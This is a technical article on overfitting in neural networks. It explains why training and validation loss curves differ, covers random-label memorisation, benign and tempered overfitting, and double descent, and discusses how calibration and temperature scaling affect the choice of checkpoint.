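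To choose between two checkpoints of an existing network, a developer needs only a paired comparison on enough examples. To claim that an architecture starts to overfit at epoch 30, or that weight decay prevents overfitting, the developer needs several runs with different seeds, and each run has to repeat every random stage that the claim covers. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) warns that runs which all start from one pretrained checkpoint leave out the variation from pretraining.

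More seeds don't make up for a small validation set. If the seed contributes variance σ²ₛ to a score and the sampling of examples contributes σ²ₑ, the average over k seeds on the same examples has a variance of roughly σ²ₛ/k + σ²ₑ, so adding seeds reduces only the first term. The skin-lesion researchers had a related problem when they trained three networks on each of five splits and treated the 15 results as independent. They later dropped the extra seeds because the peculiarities of a split affect every network trained on it.

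### Why the two curves are not comparable

Even with a sound split and a large validation set, the usual plot of training and validation loss can be misleading. Most software computes the training loss during training and the validation loss in a separate pass afterwards, so the two can differ for reasons unrelated to generalisation.

Some of these reasons involve the conditions under which the network makes its predictions. Dropout, a common remedy for overfitting, disables a random share of the network's units at each training step. Augmentation replaces the training images with altered and often harder versions. Both normally apply only during training, so they raise the training loss but not the validation loss.

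The two losses may also have different formulas. In *evaluating on training data gives different loss*, mgilson (2017) asked why one data set gave two losses. According to the documentation quoted in an answer, Keras, a deep-learning library, turns off both dropout and penalties on the weights during testing. Label smoothing has a similar effect. It lowers the target probability of the correct label slightly from 1 and shares the remainder among all the labels. With ten classes and a typical setting, the correct label gets a target of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. The smoothed loss reaches its minimum of 0.50 when the network's output matches these targets exactly, while the ordinary cross-entropy of the same output is 0.09. If that network did equally well on both sets, the plot would show a training loss of 0.50 and a validation loss of 0.09.

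Timing can also make the validation loss look lower than the training loss. The logged training loss is usually an average over the epoch, while the weights are still improving, but the validation loss is computed with the weights at the end. Suppose the training loss falls steadily from 1.0 to 0.6 during the first epoch, and the validation loss is then 0.7. The logged training loss is 0.8, so the validation loss appears to be 0.1 lower, although it is 0.1 higher than the training loss at the end of the epoch. *Training Loss > Validation Loss?* suggests shifting the training curve half an epoch to the left. This helps when the loss changes smoothly, but it doesn't correct for the effects of dropout or penalties.

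Some training programs also validate with a running average of the weights but compute the training loss with the latest weights, so the two curves describe different networks. The averaged weights are less affected by the noise of single updates, so they often have the lower loss late in training. Early in training they can be worse, because the average still includes old weights.

Finally, many schedules cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, by a factor of ten or so at certain epochs. Large steps keep the weights bouncing around a good solution, and smaller steps let them settle, so both losses can drop sharply within an epoch or two. If a cut comes in the middle of an epoch, that epoch's validation loss shows the full effect, but its logged training loss still includes the batches before the cut. The validation curve may be flat before a cut even though the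 network can still improve, so a stopping rule with too little patience may end the run just before the drop. Marking each cut on the plot helps explain these changes in the curves.

### Scoring both sets in the same way

Scoring some training examples the same way as the validation set removes nearly all of these differences. Before training starts, the developer draws a random subset of the training set, about as large as the validation set, and keeps it fixed. The network still trains on these examples. At each checkpoint, the program switches the network to evaluation mode, which turns off dropout, and computes plain cross-entropy on both sets with the same weights, without augmentation, label smoothing or penalties. If the developer plans to deploy averaged weights, both scores should use them.

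Training on an image takes roughly three times as much computation as making a prediction for it, so scoring 5,000 extra images after each epoch of 50,000 adds only about 3% to the computation. The logged training loss is still useful for checking that the optimiser works, but it belongs on a separate plot.

The correction can be large. In *Train_loss at training is much more than the actual train_loss*, a thread on the forum for the fast.ai deep-learning library, a user reported a logged training loss of 0.137 and a validation loss of 0.178. Scoring the training set again in evaluation mode gave a training loss of 0.0155, while the validation loss stayed the same. The gap was therefore about 0.16, four times the logged gap of about 0.04.

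If the validation loss is still below the training loss after this, the developer should first check the standard error of the difference, using the unpaired formula because the two sets contain different examples. A difference of several standard errors suggests that the validation examples are easier, perhaps because fewer of them are mislabeled or the mix of classes is different. In that case, the developer should recheck how the split was made.

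## Networks that fit their training data perfectly

A network with zero training error reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones. Statisticians call this interpolation. Such networks often still predict well on new data, so we can't tell from zero training error whether the test error is high or low. But we can estimate how much harm the wrong labels do.

### Training on random labels

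Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested how much standard networks can memorise in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained each network on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, first with the true labels and then with random ones. Random labels leave nothing to learn, so test accuracy can't beat the 10% expected by chance. With unchanged settings, training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer and reached almost the same training accuracy, although the team had thought it might fail or slow down badly.

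These are the results without augmentation or weight decay. The first two networks are convolutional, while the perceptrons are plain networks without shared filters.

| Network | Weights | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
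| Perceptron, 3 hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Perceptron, 1 hidden layer | 1.21 million | 100% | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

When trained on true labels, all four networks have perfect training scores, but their test accuracies differ by as much as 35 points. Training scores alone therefore cannot distinguish between them.

The result also held, with small exceptions, on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels without being tuned for the task. On CIFAR-10, networks could also fit images made of random pixels. When the team randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the random share grew. The networks therefore learned from the correct labels while memorising the wrong ones.

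A short proof shows why memorising is so easy. Given n different inputs, each a list of d numbers, a single weighted sum can turn each input into a different number. The network has one hidden unit per input, and each unit outputs zero below its threshold and rises in a straight line above it. The first threshold is just below the smallest number, the second is between the smallest and the next, and so on. The input with the smallest number then activates only the first unit, and each later input activates one more. The output weights can therefore be set one at a time, each correcting the output for one more input. This network needs 2n + d weights. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that is 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network.

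### What the experiment refuted

Only the labels changed between the two versions of the experiment, yet the small Inception network's generalisation gap grew from 14 points to 90. Nothing that stayed the same can therefore explain why the gap was small with true labels.

This rules out several popular explanations. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can match random labels of +1 and −1:

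R̂ₙ(H) = E_σ [ sup over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) ].

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. If networks can fit any random labels, it is close to its maximum of 1, and generalization bounds based on it are too loose to be useful. Uniform stability, which measures how much a trained model can change when one training example is replaced, doesn't depend on whether the labels are true or random.

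Regularisation could not be the main explanation either. The small Inception network reached 89.1% test accuracy with augmentation and weight decay, only about three points higher than without them. On ImageNet, a network with dropout and weight decay still fitted 91.2% of the random labels.

The experiment didn't refute any theorem of statistical learning theory. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that the classical theorems guarantee a small gap when the class of models is simple. They don't imply a large gap when the class is complex.

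The experiment also left open the possibility that a perfect fit does harm. On ImageNet with true labels and no regularisation, test accuracy peaked at 63.2% during training and ended at 59.8%. With weight decay alone, it fell from 72.6% to 67.2%. Choosing the peak on the test set slightly overstates its accuracy, but a checkpoint better than the final one was probably available. Zhang and colleagues saw no such benefit from stopping early on CIFAR-10.

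### The cost of wrong labels for nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour classification is simple enough that we can calculate how much fitting wrong labels reduces accuracy. Suppose there are two classes, and so many training examples that a new example and its closest neighbours nearly always have the same true label. Suppose also that each label is flipped with probability 10%, independently of everything else.

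With one neighbour, the classifier copies the closest training label, so it has zero training error, like the regression version. On new examples with clean labels, it is wrong whenever the copied label was flipped, which is 10% of the time. If 10% of the new labels are also flipped, it is wrong when exactly one of the two labels was flipped, which happens 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9).

The Bayes error is the lowest error that any predictor can reach. Here it is 0% on clean labels and 10% on noisy ones. Copying the nearest neighbour's label gives an error 10 points above the Bayes error on clean labels and 8 points above it on noisy ones. Taking a majority vote among more neighbours reduces this excess error.

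| Neighbours | Training error | Error on clean labels | Error on noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% | 18% |
| 3 | 9% | 2.8% | 12.2% |
| 25 | 10% | about 0% | 10% |

With three neighbours, a prediction differs from the clean label only if at least two of the three neighbours' labels were flipped, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. The classifier's predictions now differ from 9% of its training labels, nearly all of which were flipped. The best classifier in the table has the highest training error.

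### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning procedures by how their expected error changes as the training set grows. Let Rₙ be a procedure's expected error after training on n examples, R* the Bayes error, and K the number of equally common classes.

| Type | Limit of Rₙ in classification | Limit of Rₙ in regression |
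|---|---|---|
| Benign | R* | R* |
| Tempered | between R* and 1 − 1/K | above R* but finite |
| Catastrophic | 1 − 1/K, the error of random guessing | infinite |

One-nearest-neighbour is tempered, because its error on clean labels stays at 10% however large the training set is. If the number of neighbours grows slowly with the size of the training set, the method becomes benign but no longer interpolates, so Mallinar and colleagues call it benign "fitting" and reserve "overfitting" for methods that interpolate. A polynomial with as many coefficients as data points is catastrophic. These three terms describe how a procedure behaves across many training set sizes, so a single training run can't show which one applies.

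To classify real networks, the team used noise profiles, which plot a procedure's test error in the limit of infinite training data against the amount of noise added to the training labels. Since infinite training sets are impossible, they plotted the curve for increasingly large ones and looked at where it settled. A benign procedure's curve falls to the Bayes error at every moderate noise level, whereas a tempered one's settles above it.

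The main test used a Wide ResNet, a 28-layer convolutional network with ten times the usual number of filters. It learned to separate animals from vehicles in eight of the CIFAR-10 classes, with between 0% and 50% of the training labels flipped. Training continued until the network fit every training label, including the flipped ones. Test error on clean labels, averaged over three runs, rose with the share of flipped labels, and the extra error remained as the training set grew, so the overfitting was tempered.

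The curves for classification all seemed to approach straight lines with a slope of one, so flipping 10% of the labels lowers accuracy by about 10 points. One-nearest-neighbour behaves the same way. Going by this slope, wrong labels may account for roughly two of the five points of test error in network A, the invented example with 2% wrong labels.

Errors in the test labels also affect the measured error. If a classifier's error on clean labels is e, and a share ε of the test labels is flipped independently, its measured error is e + ε − 2eε. When e and ε are both 10%, the measured error is again 18%.

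Networks whose training was stopped early did much better. Mallinar and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on photographs of the digits 0 and 1 from house numbers, using cross-validation to choose when to stop. Its error approached zero as the training set grew, even with substantial label noise. When the same network was trained to interpolate, its error settled at a level that rose linearly with the label noise. Plain networks that separated odd from even handwritten digits showed the same contrast between one epoch of training and a perfect fit.

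In a small regression experiment, the true answer was always 1, and the training targets had added noise of variance 1. Test error quickly approached the best possible value. It began to rise once training error fell below the noise variance, because from then on the network could reduce training error only by fitting noise.

These experiments support fairly well the claim that interpolating networks show tempered overfitting, but only on data sets of moderate size. The eight CIFAR-10 classes contain 40,000 training images, so the behavior as the training set grows without bound is an extrapolation. Mallinar and colleagues leave open whether overfitting in interpolating networks is benign on some other tasks.

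### How linear regression can hide noise

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) proved that a linear regression model can fit its training data exactly, noise included, and still predict new data well. When a model has more coefficients than training examples, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly. The theorem concerns the set with the smallest sum of squares, called the minimum-norm solution.

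Suppose there are 100 training examples, each with one strong feature of variance 1 and 10,000 weak features of variance 0.0001, all independent with mean zero. Each example's weak features act as a fingerprint with a squared length of about 1, while the inner product of two different fingerprints is typically only about 0.01. The minimum-norm solution uses the strong feature to fit the real pattern and fits each example's leftover noise by adding a multiple of that example's fingerprint to the coefficients.

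A new example's fingerprint is almost at right angles to all 100 stored fingerprints, so the stored noise barely affects the new example's prediction. Each stored fingerprint adds about 0.0001 times the noise variance to the expected squared error, so all 100 together add about 0.01 times the noise variance. Estimating the strong coefficient from 100 examples adds about another 0.01 times.

The theorem covers any pattern of feature variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … (strictly, the eigenvalues of the features' covariance). Suppose the first k directions are strong. The effective number of weak directions is

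R_k = (Σᵢ﹥ₖ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ﹥ₖ λᵢ²,

and for a suitable cut-off k the noise raises the expected squared error, up to constant factors, by

σ²(k/n + n/R_k).

In the example, k is 1 and R_k is 10,000, which gives the two terms of 0.01. Overfitting is benign only when there are far fewer strong directions than n and far more weak ones than n. The total variance must also be small compared with n, or the minimum-norm solution shrinks the real pattern too much.

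Mallinar and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they held the task's dimension fixed and let only the training set grow, as happens when someone collects more photographs of the same kind. Benign overfitting is easiest when the number of features grows faster than the number of examples, because the extra features can absorb more noise.

The two analyses agree where they overlap. With a fixed, infinite list of variances, Bartlett and colleagues found that overfitting is benign only if the variances shrink extremely slowly, for instance like 1/(k ln² k). If they shrink like 1/k^α with α above 1, overfitting isn't benign. Mallinar and colleagues calculated that the error then tends to ασ², where σ² is the lowest possible error, so the method is tempered. In one common kernel method (linear regression on a very large set of features computed from the inputs), α is about 1 + 1/d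 for data of dimension d, so the excess error shrinks as the dimension rises. This calculation uses an approximation from statistical physics, but simulations matched it closely.

Neither result covers ordinary deep networks. Very wide networks behave approximately like linear models with a huge number of features, but Bartlett and colleagues note that their theorem's independence assumption fails even for these networks.

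### Later proofs

*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) extends the linear result to solutions that are smallest by measures other than the sum of squares. The proof again splits the feature directions into two groups. The first must contain far fewer directions than there are training examples, and the second must have a large effective dimension.

Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, proved that overfitting is tempered in deep networks with binary weights that fit all N training labels, whether the network chosen is the one with the fewest weights or one drawn at random from all those that fit. They assumed that a fixed "teacher" network produces the true labels and that noise then flips a share ε of them.

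Their argument depends on how much information the flips contain. Describing which labels were flipped takes about H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) bits per example, or 0.47 bits when ε is 10%. Harel and colleagues showed that a network can store the flips in little more than N·H(ε) binary weights. There are about 2^(N·H(ε)) ways to set that many weights. A network with true error e fits N independent examples with probability (1 − e)ᴺ, so the expected number of networks with this error that fit everything is roughly

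2^(N·H(ε)) × (1 − e)ᴺ.

This tends to zero if e is above 1 − 2^(−H(ε)), which is 28% when 10% of the labels are flipped. A small network that fits all its training data is therefore very unlikely to have a higher error than that. If the flips are independent of the inputs, the error is close to 2ε(1 − ε), or 18%, the same as for one-nearest-neighbour. The theorem doesn't cover networks trained by gradient descent, which neither minimises the number of weights nor draws networks at random.

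### Double descent in model size

Minimum-norm regression also explains why test error can rise and then fall as a model gains parameters. Suppose all p features are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, the label noise has variance 1, and there are n training examples. Write X for the n × p table of training inputs. Let p be less than n first, so that the least-squares solution is unique. The noise then adds the trace of (XᵀX)⁻¹ to the expected squared error on new data. Above n, the minimum-norm solution adds the trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹ instead. For Gaussian inputs, the averages of these traces are

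p/(n − p − 1) when p < n − 1, and n/(p − n − 1) when p > n + 1.

With 100 training examples, this variance is:

| Features p | 10 | 50 | 90 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.11 | 1.02 | 10 | 11.1 | 1.01 | 0.11 |

At 99, 100 and 101 features, the average is infinite. Near this threshold, the model has barely enough freedom to fit every label. Some combinations of features hardly vary across the training examples, so fitting the noise requires enormous coefficients on them. New examples vary more in those directions, and the enormous coefficients turn that variation into large errors. With 1,000 features, many solutions fit, and the smallest one has modest coefficients.

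These figures omit bias, which can reverse the conclusion. When p exceeds n, the minimum-norm solution captures on average only n/p of the squared length of the true coefficient vector. With 1,000 features, it misses 90%. If the squares of the true coefficients add up to 10, the squared bias is 9 and the total excess error is 9.1, compared with 10 for a model that always predicts zero. The large model has low variance here mainly because it has learned very little. More parameters help when a few strong features hold most of the pattern, as in the fingerprint example.

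Real networks can also show a second descent. Wilson reproduced one by widening a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100. The second descent is less common in ordinary practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it isn't expected with early stopping and is generally absent from studies of how language models improve with size. A similar rise and fall can occur over training time while the network's size stays fixed.

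### Whether parameters measure complexity

*A U-turn on Double Descent* argues that some well-known examples of the second descent come from a change in how the experimenters add parameters. In one example from Belkin and colleagues, a decision tree gains leaves until it fits the data perfectly and can't grow any further. The experimenters then average more and more full-sized trees, and test error starts to fall again exactly when they make this switch. When Curth and two co-authors varied one quantity at a time, more leaves gave the usual U-shape or a curve that fell and levelled off, and more trees never made the error rise. They could move or remove the peak by switching from leaves to trees earlier.

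The switch is less obvious in linear regression. With more features than the n training examples, the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to a two-step method. The first step compresses the features into n combinations without looking at the labels, and the second fits ordinary least squares to those combinations. Extra features improve the combinations but don't add to the number of fitted coefficients. Alternating between the two ways of adding parameters produced curves with several peaks.

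The paper's other argument, that the U-shape returns when error is plotted against the effective number of parameters, is weaker than it looks. For a method that predicts with a weighted sum of training labels, the effective number is n times the average sum of squared weights on new inputs. Label noise adds variance to a prediction equal to σ² times the same sum of squares. The variance part of the error therefore rises linearly with the effective number almost by definition. The experiments with separate leaves and trees don't have this problem.

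The paper also explains why statisticians might have missed double descent. They often measured error on new outcomes at the training inputs, as Efron did. An interpolating model predicts each training outcome exactly, so its expected squared error on a new outcome at the same input is always 2σ², however many parameters it has. The same is true of one-nearest-neighbour regression. The paper deliberately leaves out deep networks, so it remains open whether a similar switch explains double descent there.

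### Whether deep learning needs a new theory

Wilson argues that interpolation and double descent need no new theory, partly because older models behave the same way. A Gaussian process, a regression method that can be equivalent to an infinitely wide network, fitted CIFAR-10 with no training errors even when some labels were changed. Its test accuracy was reasonable and fell steadily as more labels were changed, much as in the random-label experiments. Wilson also traces double descent to papers from 1989.

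Wilson also argues from a bound that weights each classifier instead of counting them all. Earlier work used such bounds to show, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. Such bounds can also distinguish true labels from random ones, because a network that has memorised random labels can't be compressed much.

Wilson uses "benign overfitting" loosely, for models that can fit noise but still predict well on structured data. The bound can't establish that overfitting is benign in the strict sense. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, a network that fits them all must contain at least 0.47 bits per example on average, whatever weights one chose beforehand. Putting this into the formula gives a margin of at least 0.40, so the bound guarantees at best that the error is below about 40%, while the lowest possible error on the noisy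 labels is 10%.

Sterkenburg and colleagues question the appeal to simplicity in many of the newer explanations. Classical theory relies on the simplicity of the whole class of models, so a small class of complicated functions has the same guarantee as an equally small class of simple ones. The simplicity of a single model depends on the language used to describe it, and they know of no theorem that connects such simplicity to generalisation. They conclude that calling a low-norm or compressible network "simple" presents a substantial assumption as an application of Occam's razor.

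The weighted bound applies to single models, but it isn't the missing theorem. It holds for any weights fixed in advance, including weights that favour complicated functions, so it is useful only if training tends to find networks that were given high weights. The bound doesn't explain why that should happen. Wilson suggests that good solutions take up far more of the space of possible parameters than bad ones, and cites an experiment in which researchers drew parameters at random until the loss was low. The resulting networks predicted about as well as trained ones. Wilson still regards it as an open question why larger networks seem to favour compressible solutions more strongly.

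Zhang and colleagues had already found that a solution's norm, one measure of its simplicity, can be a poor guide to its test error. When they fitted handwritten digits exactly with a minimum-norm kernel method, the solution had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390, but the test error fell to 0.6%.

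## When validation loss rises but accuracy does not fall

A network that labels every training image correctly can still lower its training loss by giving those labels higher probabilities. This also makes its validation predictions more confident, including the wrong ones, whose loss then increases. Accuracy depends only on which label has the highest probability, so validation loss can rise for many epochs while validation accuracy stays level or improves.

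### Two checkpoints in opposite order

Suppose a network sorts images into two classes. At checkpoint 1, it is right on 90% of the validation images and always gives its chosen class a probability of 0.90. At checkpoint 2, after more training, it is right on 92% but always gives its chosen class a probability of 0.99. The table shows, in rounded figures, how much the right and wrong answers each add to the average loss.

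| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Confidence | Loss from right answers | Loss from wrong answers | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.095 | 0.230 | 0.325 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.368 | 0.378 |
| 2, adjusted | 92% | 0.92 | 0.077 | 0.202 | 0.279 |

The loss on a wrong answer is −log 0.10, or 2.30, at checkpoint 1 and −log 0.01, or 4.61, at checkpoint 2. Checkpoint 2 makes a fifth fewer mistakes, but the loss on each one is twice as large. The 8% of images it gets wrong contribute 98% of its loss.

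The last row shows the result of a simple correction, dividing checkpoint 2's logits by about 1.88. Logits are the numbers a network's last layer produces, one per class, and the probabilities depend on the differences between them. With two classes, the difference is log(p/(1 − p)), which is 4.60 for a probability of 0.99 and 2.44 for 0.92, so the division turns every 0.99 into 0.92. The larger logit stays larger, so no decision changes, but the loss falls to 0.279, well below that of checkpoint 1. The same correction can't help checkpoint 1, because its confidence already matches its accuracy.

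Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) call this method temperature scaling in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. The divisor is the temperature. Developers keep the network's weights fixed and choose the temperature that gives the lowest validation loss.

### Why confidence keeps growing

A linear classifier shows how larger weights produce the extra confidence. Each example has a score that is positive if the classifier labels it correctly and negative if it doesn't. The cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−score)), and doubling the weights doubles every score. This cuts the loss from 0.127 to 0.018 for an example with a score of 2, but raises it from 2.127 to 4.018 for one with a score of −2.

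Training data are linearly separable if some choice of weights gives every training example a positive score. Longer weight vectors in that direction then always lower the training loss, so no finite weights minimise it. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what gradient descent does in this case. With a small enough fixed step size, the weights after t steps are

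w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets. The vector ŵ is the shortest one that gives every training example a score of at least 1. Its direction is the maximum-margin direction, which puts the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the closest training examples.

The closest examples determine the direction because each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks roughly as e^(−score). An example with a score of 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with a score of 20. As the model's weights grow, the contributions of all but the closest examples become negligible.

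The training loss falls as 1/t, but the error in the direction of the weights shrinks only as 1/log t. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the training loss falls by a factor of about 1,000, while the weights only double in length and the error in their direction halves. Accuracy depends on the direction, so it can still be improving when the training loss is almost zero. But if ŵ gives a validation example a score of −m, the loss on that example grows roughly as m log t, without limit, so one such example is enough to make the validation loss rise eventually.

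*From Approximation to Emergence* also stresses this distinction between the scale of the weights and their direction. It compares the maximum-margin direction to the minimum-norm solution in linear regression, because gradient descent selects each from infinitely many perfect fits. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, extended the result to linear networks of any depth and showed that it fails for losses that shrink too slowly as the score rises. Soudry and colleagues add that other optimisers, such as Adam, can converge in other directions. These theorems don't cover the nonlinear networks people normally train, and weight decay prevents the weights from growing without limit, but similar behaviour appears in experiments.

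### Calibration error and refinement

A network is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often it is right. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. A common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. With predictions grouped into bins by confidence, it is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. It is zero for checkpoint 1 and 0.07 for checkpoint 2.

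Cross-entropy combines calibration with a second quantity. Let f be the probabilities that the network gives for an example, and let C be the true class frequencies among all examples that get exactly those probabilities. The average loss on these examples is −Σ Cₖ log fₖ. Adding and subtracting Σ Cₖ log Cₖ, then averaging over all predictions, gives

expected loss = E[Σ Cₖ log(Cₖ/fₖ)] + E[−Σ Cₖ log Cₖ].

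The first term is the calibration error, measured in the units of the loss. It is zero only if the predicted probabilities are right. The second term is the refinement error, which measures how uncertain the label remains once we know the network's output. It is low when the outputs separate the classes well, even if the predicted probabilities are wrong.

| Checkpoint | Calibration error | Refinement error | Loss |
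|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 2 | 0.099 | 0.279 | 0.378 |

Between the checkpoints, refinement improved by 0.046 and calibration worsened by 0.099, so the total went up.

In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) proved that the refinement error is the lowest loss achievable by converting the network's outputs into new probabilities with any function. The calibration error is how much this conversion reduces the loss. Allowing literally any function is too permissive, because if a network gave every possible image a unique output, some function could convert each output into the ideal probabilities. The refinement error would then be as low as possible, however jumbled the outputs were. On a finite validation set, such a flexible function could also memorise the labels.

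Berta and colleagues therefore allow only temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number. They estimate refinement error as the loss after scaling, and calibration error as the reduction in loss. These estimates are imperfect because one temperature can't correct a network that is overconfident about cats and underconfident about dogs. They are exact in a simple model where two equally common classes have bell-shaped distributions of the same shape and a linear classifier separates them. Refinement error then depends only on the direction of the weight vector, and for any useful direction, calibration error is zero at one length of the vector.

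The expected calibration error is less reliable. Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors*, warn that the choice of bins can change the result significantly. *On-manifold Adversarial Data Augmentation Improves Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) found that temperature scaling worsened a similar binned measure for networks that were already fairly well calibrated. The temperature that minimises the loss may not minimise the binned error.

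### Early evidence from image classifiers

Guo and colleagues saw this disagreement in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100. At epoch 250, the learning rate dropped by a factor of ten, and both test loss and test error immediately fell. The loss then rose for the rest of training, while the error fell from 29% to 27%. They concluded that the network's classifications had improved at the expense of its probability estimates.

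Guo and colleagues also varied the amount of weight decay. Calibration kept improving with stronger weight decay well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. This fits the idea that large weights contribute to overconfidence, but the researchers didn't claim to have established the cause.

In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 and computed the test loss separately for correctly and incorrectly classified images. After they cut the learning rate at epoch 150, the overall test loss rose markedly, but the average loss on correctly classified images kept falling. The increase therefore came from the misclassified images, as the network became more and more confident in its wrong answers.

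The sets of correctly and incorrectly classified images change from epoch to epoch, which makes their average losses harder to compare. If the network corrects its mildest mistakes, the average loss of the remaining mistakes rises even if no prediction has become more extreme. But those corrections would lower the overall loss. Since the overall loss rose, the loss on some individual images must have increased.

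Mukhoti and colleagues also tested the role of the weights by training with focal loss, which multiplies the cross-entropy loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the correct class. Raising a probability that is already high then reduces the loss by less than it would with cross-entropy. The last layer's weights were larger with focal loss than with cross-entropy at first, but the order reversed between epochs 150 and 250, around when the cross-entropy network was becoming miscalibrated. The focal-loss networks' test loss stayed low.

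Stopping the cross-entropy network early didn't solve the problem. The checkpoint with the best validation calibration was better calibrated on the test set, but its test error was significantly higher. Calibration alone is a poor basis for choosing a checkpoint, because a network that outputs the overall class frequencies for every input is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the classes apart.

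Good calibration on the training set is weak evidence of good calibration on new data. *ESD* (Yoon, Tee and colleagues, 2023) shows a run in which the expected calibration error went to zero on the training set while it rose on the test set. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which a small network was trained on CIFAR-10 with Muon, a recent optimiser, and its calibration error was almost zero on the training set but stayed high on the test set.

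They explain this with margins. An example's margin is the logit of its correct class minus the highest other logit. They prove that, with K classes, the expected calibration error is at most K − 1 times the average of e^(−m), where m is the smallest margin within a small distance of the example. Training makes the margins of the training examples large, so the bound becomes small on the training set. But every wrongly classified test example has a negative margin, and nothing in training raises that margin. One such example with m = −5 adds e⁵, or about 148, to the sum being averaged. The bound is then often too loose to guarantee anything about test calibration, but it shows why a few bad mistakes matter so much.

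### Validation loss after temperature scaling

If validation loss rises only because of overconfidence, the rise should disappear when we adjust the temperature at each checkpoint. Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020), in *Small Data, Big Decisions*, tried this on networks trained on anywhere from a few examples per class to the full data set. They set aside 10% of the available data for calibration and alternated ordinary training steps with steps that adjusted the temperature on the held-out examples. The temperature did not affect the network's weights.

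For a 101-layer network trained on small subsets of ImageNet, the ordinary loss on new images showed severe overfitting, while the error rate mostly levelled off, as did the temperature-adjusted loss. Across many architectures and training set sizes, the adjusted loss at the end of training correlated strongly with the error rate, so most of the apparent overfitting was overconfidence.

A small part of the apparent overfitting was real. Bornschein and colleagues regularly saw performance deteriorate slightly around the time the training error stopped falling quickly. Larger models and better-tuned learning rates usually reduced this deterioration, but early stopping could still help.

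*Post-Hoc Reversal* (Ranjan, Garg and colleagues, 2024) found similar results on CIFAR-10 images with labels from human annotators. In the noisiest version, about 40% of the labels were wrong. The best temperature rose over the course of training, as we would expect from growing overconfidence. Adjusting it aligned the loss and error curves, so one checkpoint could do well on both. However, the network's error rate was lowest at about epoch 5 and then got worse, which temperature scaling cannot fix because it never changes which class the network ranks first.

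### Refine first, calibrate afterwards

We can correct calibration after training, so Berta and colleagues propose choosing the checkpoint with the lowest temperature-adjusted validation loss and then applying the temperature. Choosing by the ordinary loss is a compromise between calibration error and refinement error. In their example run on CIFAR-10, calibration error reached its minimum before refinement error did, and total loss was lowest when neither error was at its minimum. They trained that network without weight decay to make the effect larger, so the run doesn't show how large the effect usually is.

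Their main image experiments did use weight decay. They trained each of two networks ten times on each of three data sets and held out 10% of the training images for validation. The table compares checkpoints chosen by ordinary and by adjusted validation loss. All test losses were measured after temperature scaling, so the differences come only from the choice of checkpoint. SVHN is a set of house-number photographs.

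| Data set | Network | Test loss: ordinary choice | Test loss: adjusted choice | Accuracy: ordinary choice | Accuracy: adjusted choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 0.123 | 0.120 | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 1.015 | 0.983 | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 0.798 | 0.771 | 78.4% | 78.5% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 0.120 | 0.119 | 96.9% | 97.0% |
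| SVHN | WideResNet | 0.109 | 0.109 | 97.3% | 97.3% |

The adjusted loss never made test loss worse, but the gains were modest. Test loss fell by 2% to 4% on the CIFAR datasets and hardly at all on SVHN. Accuracy improved by about half a percentage point on CIFAR-10 and didn't clearly change on the other datasets.

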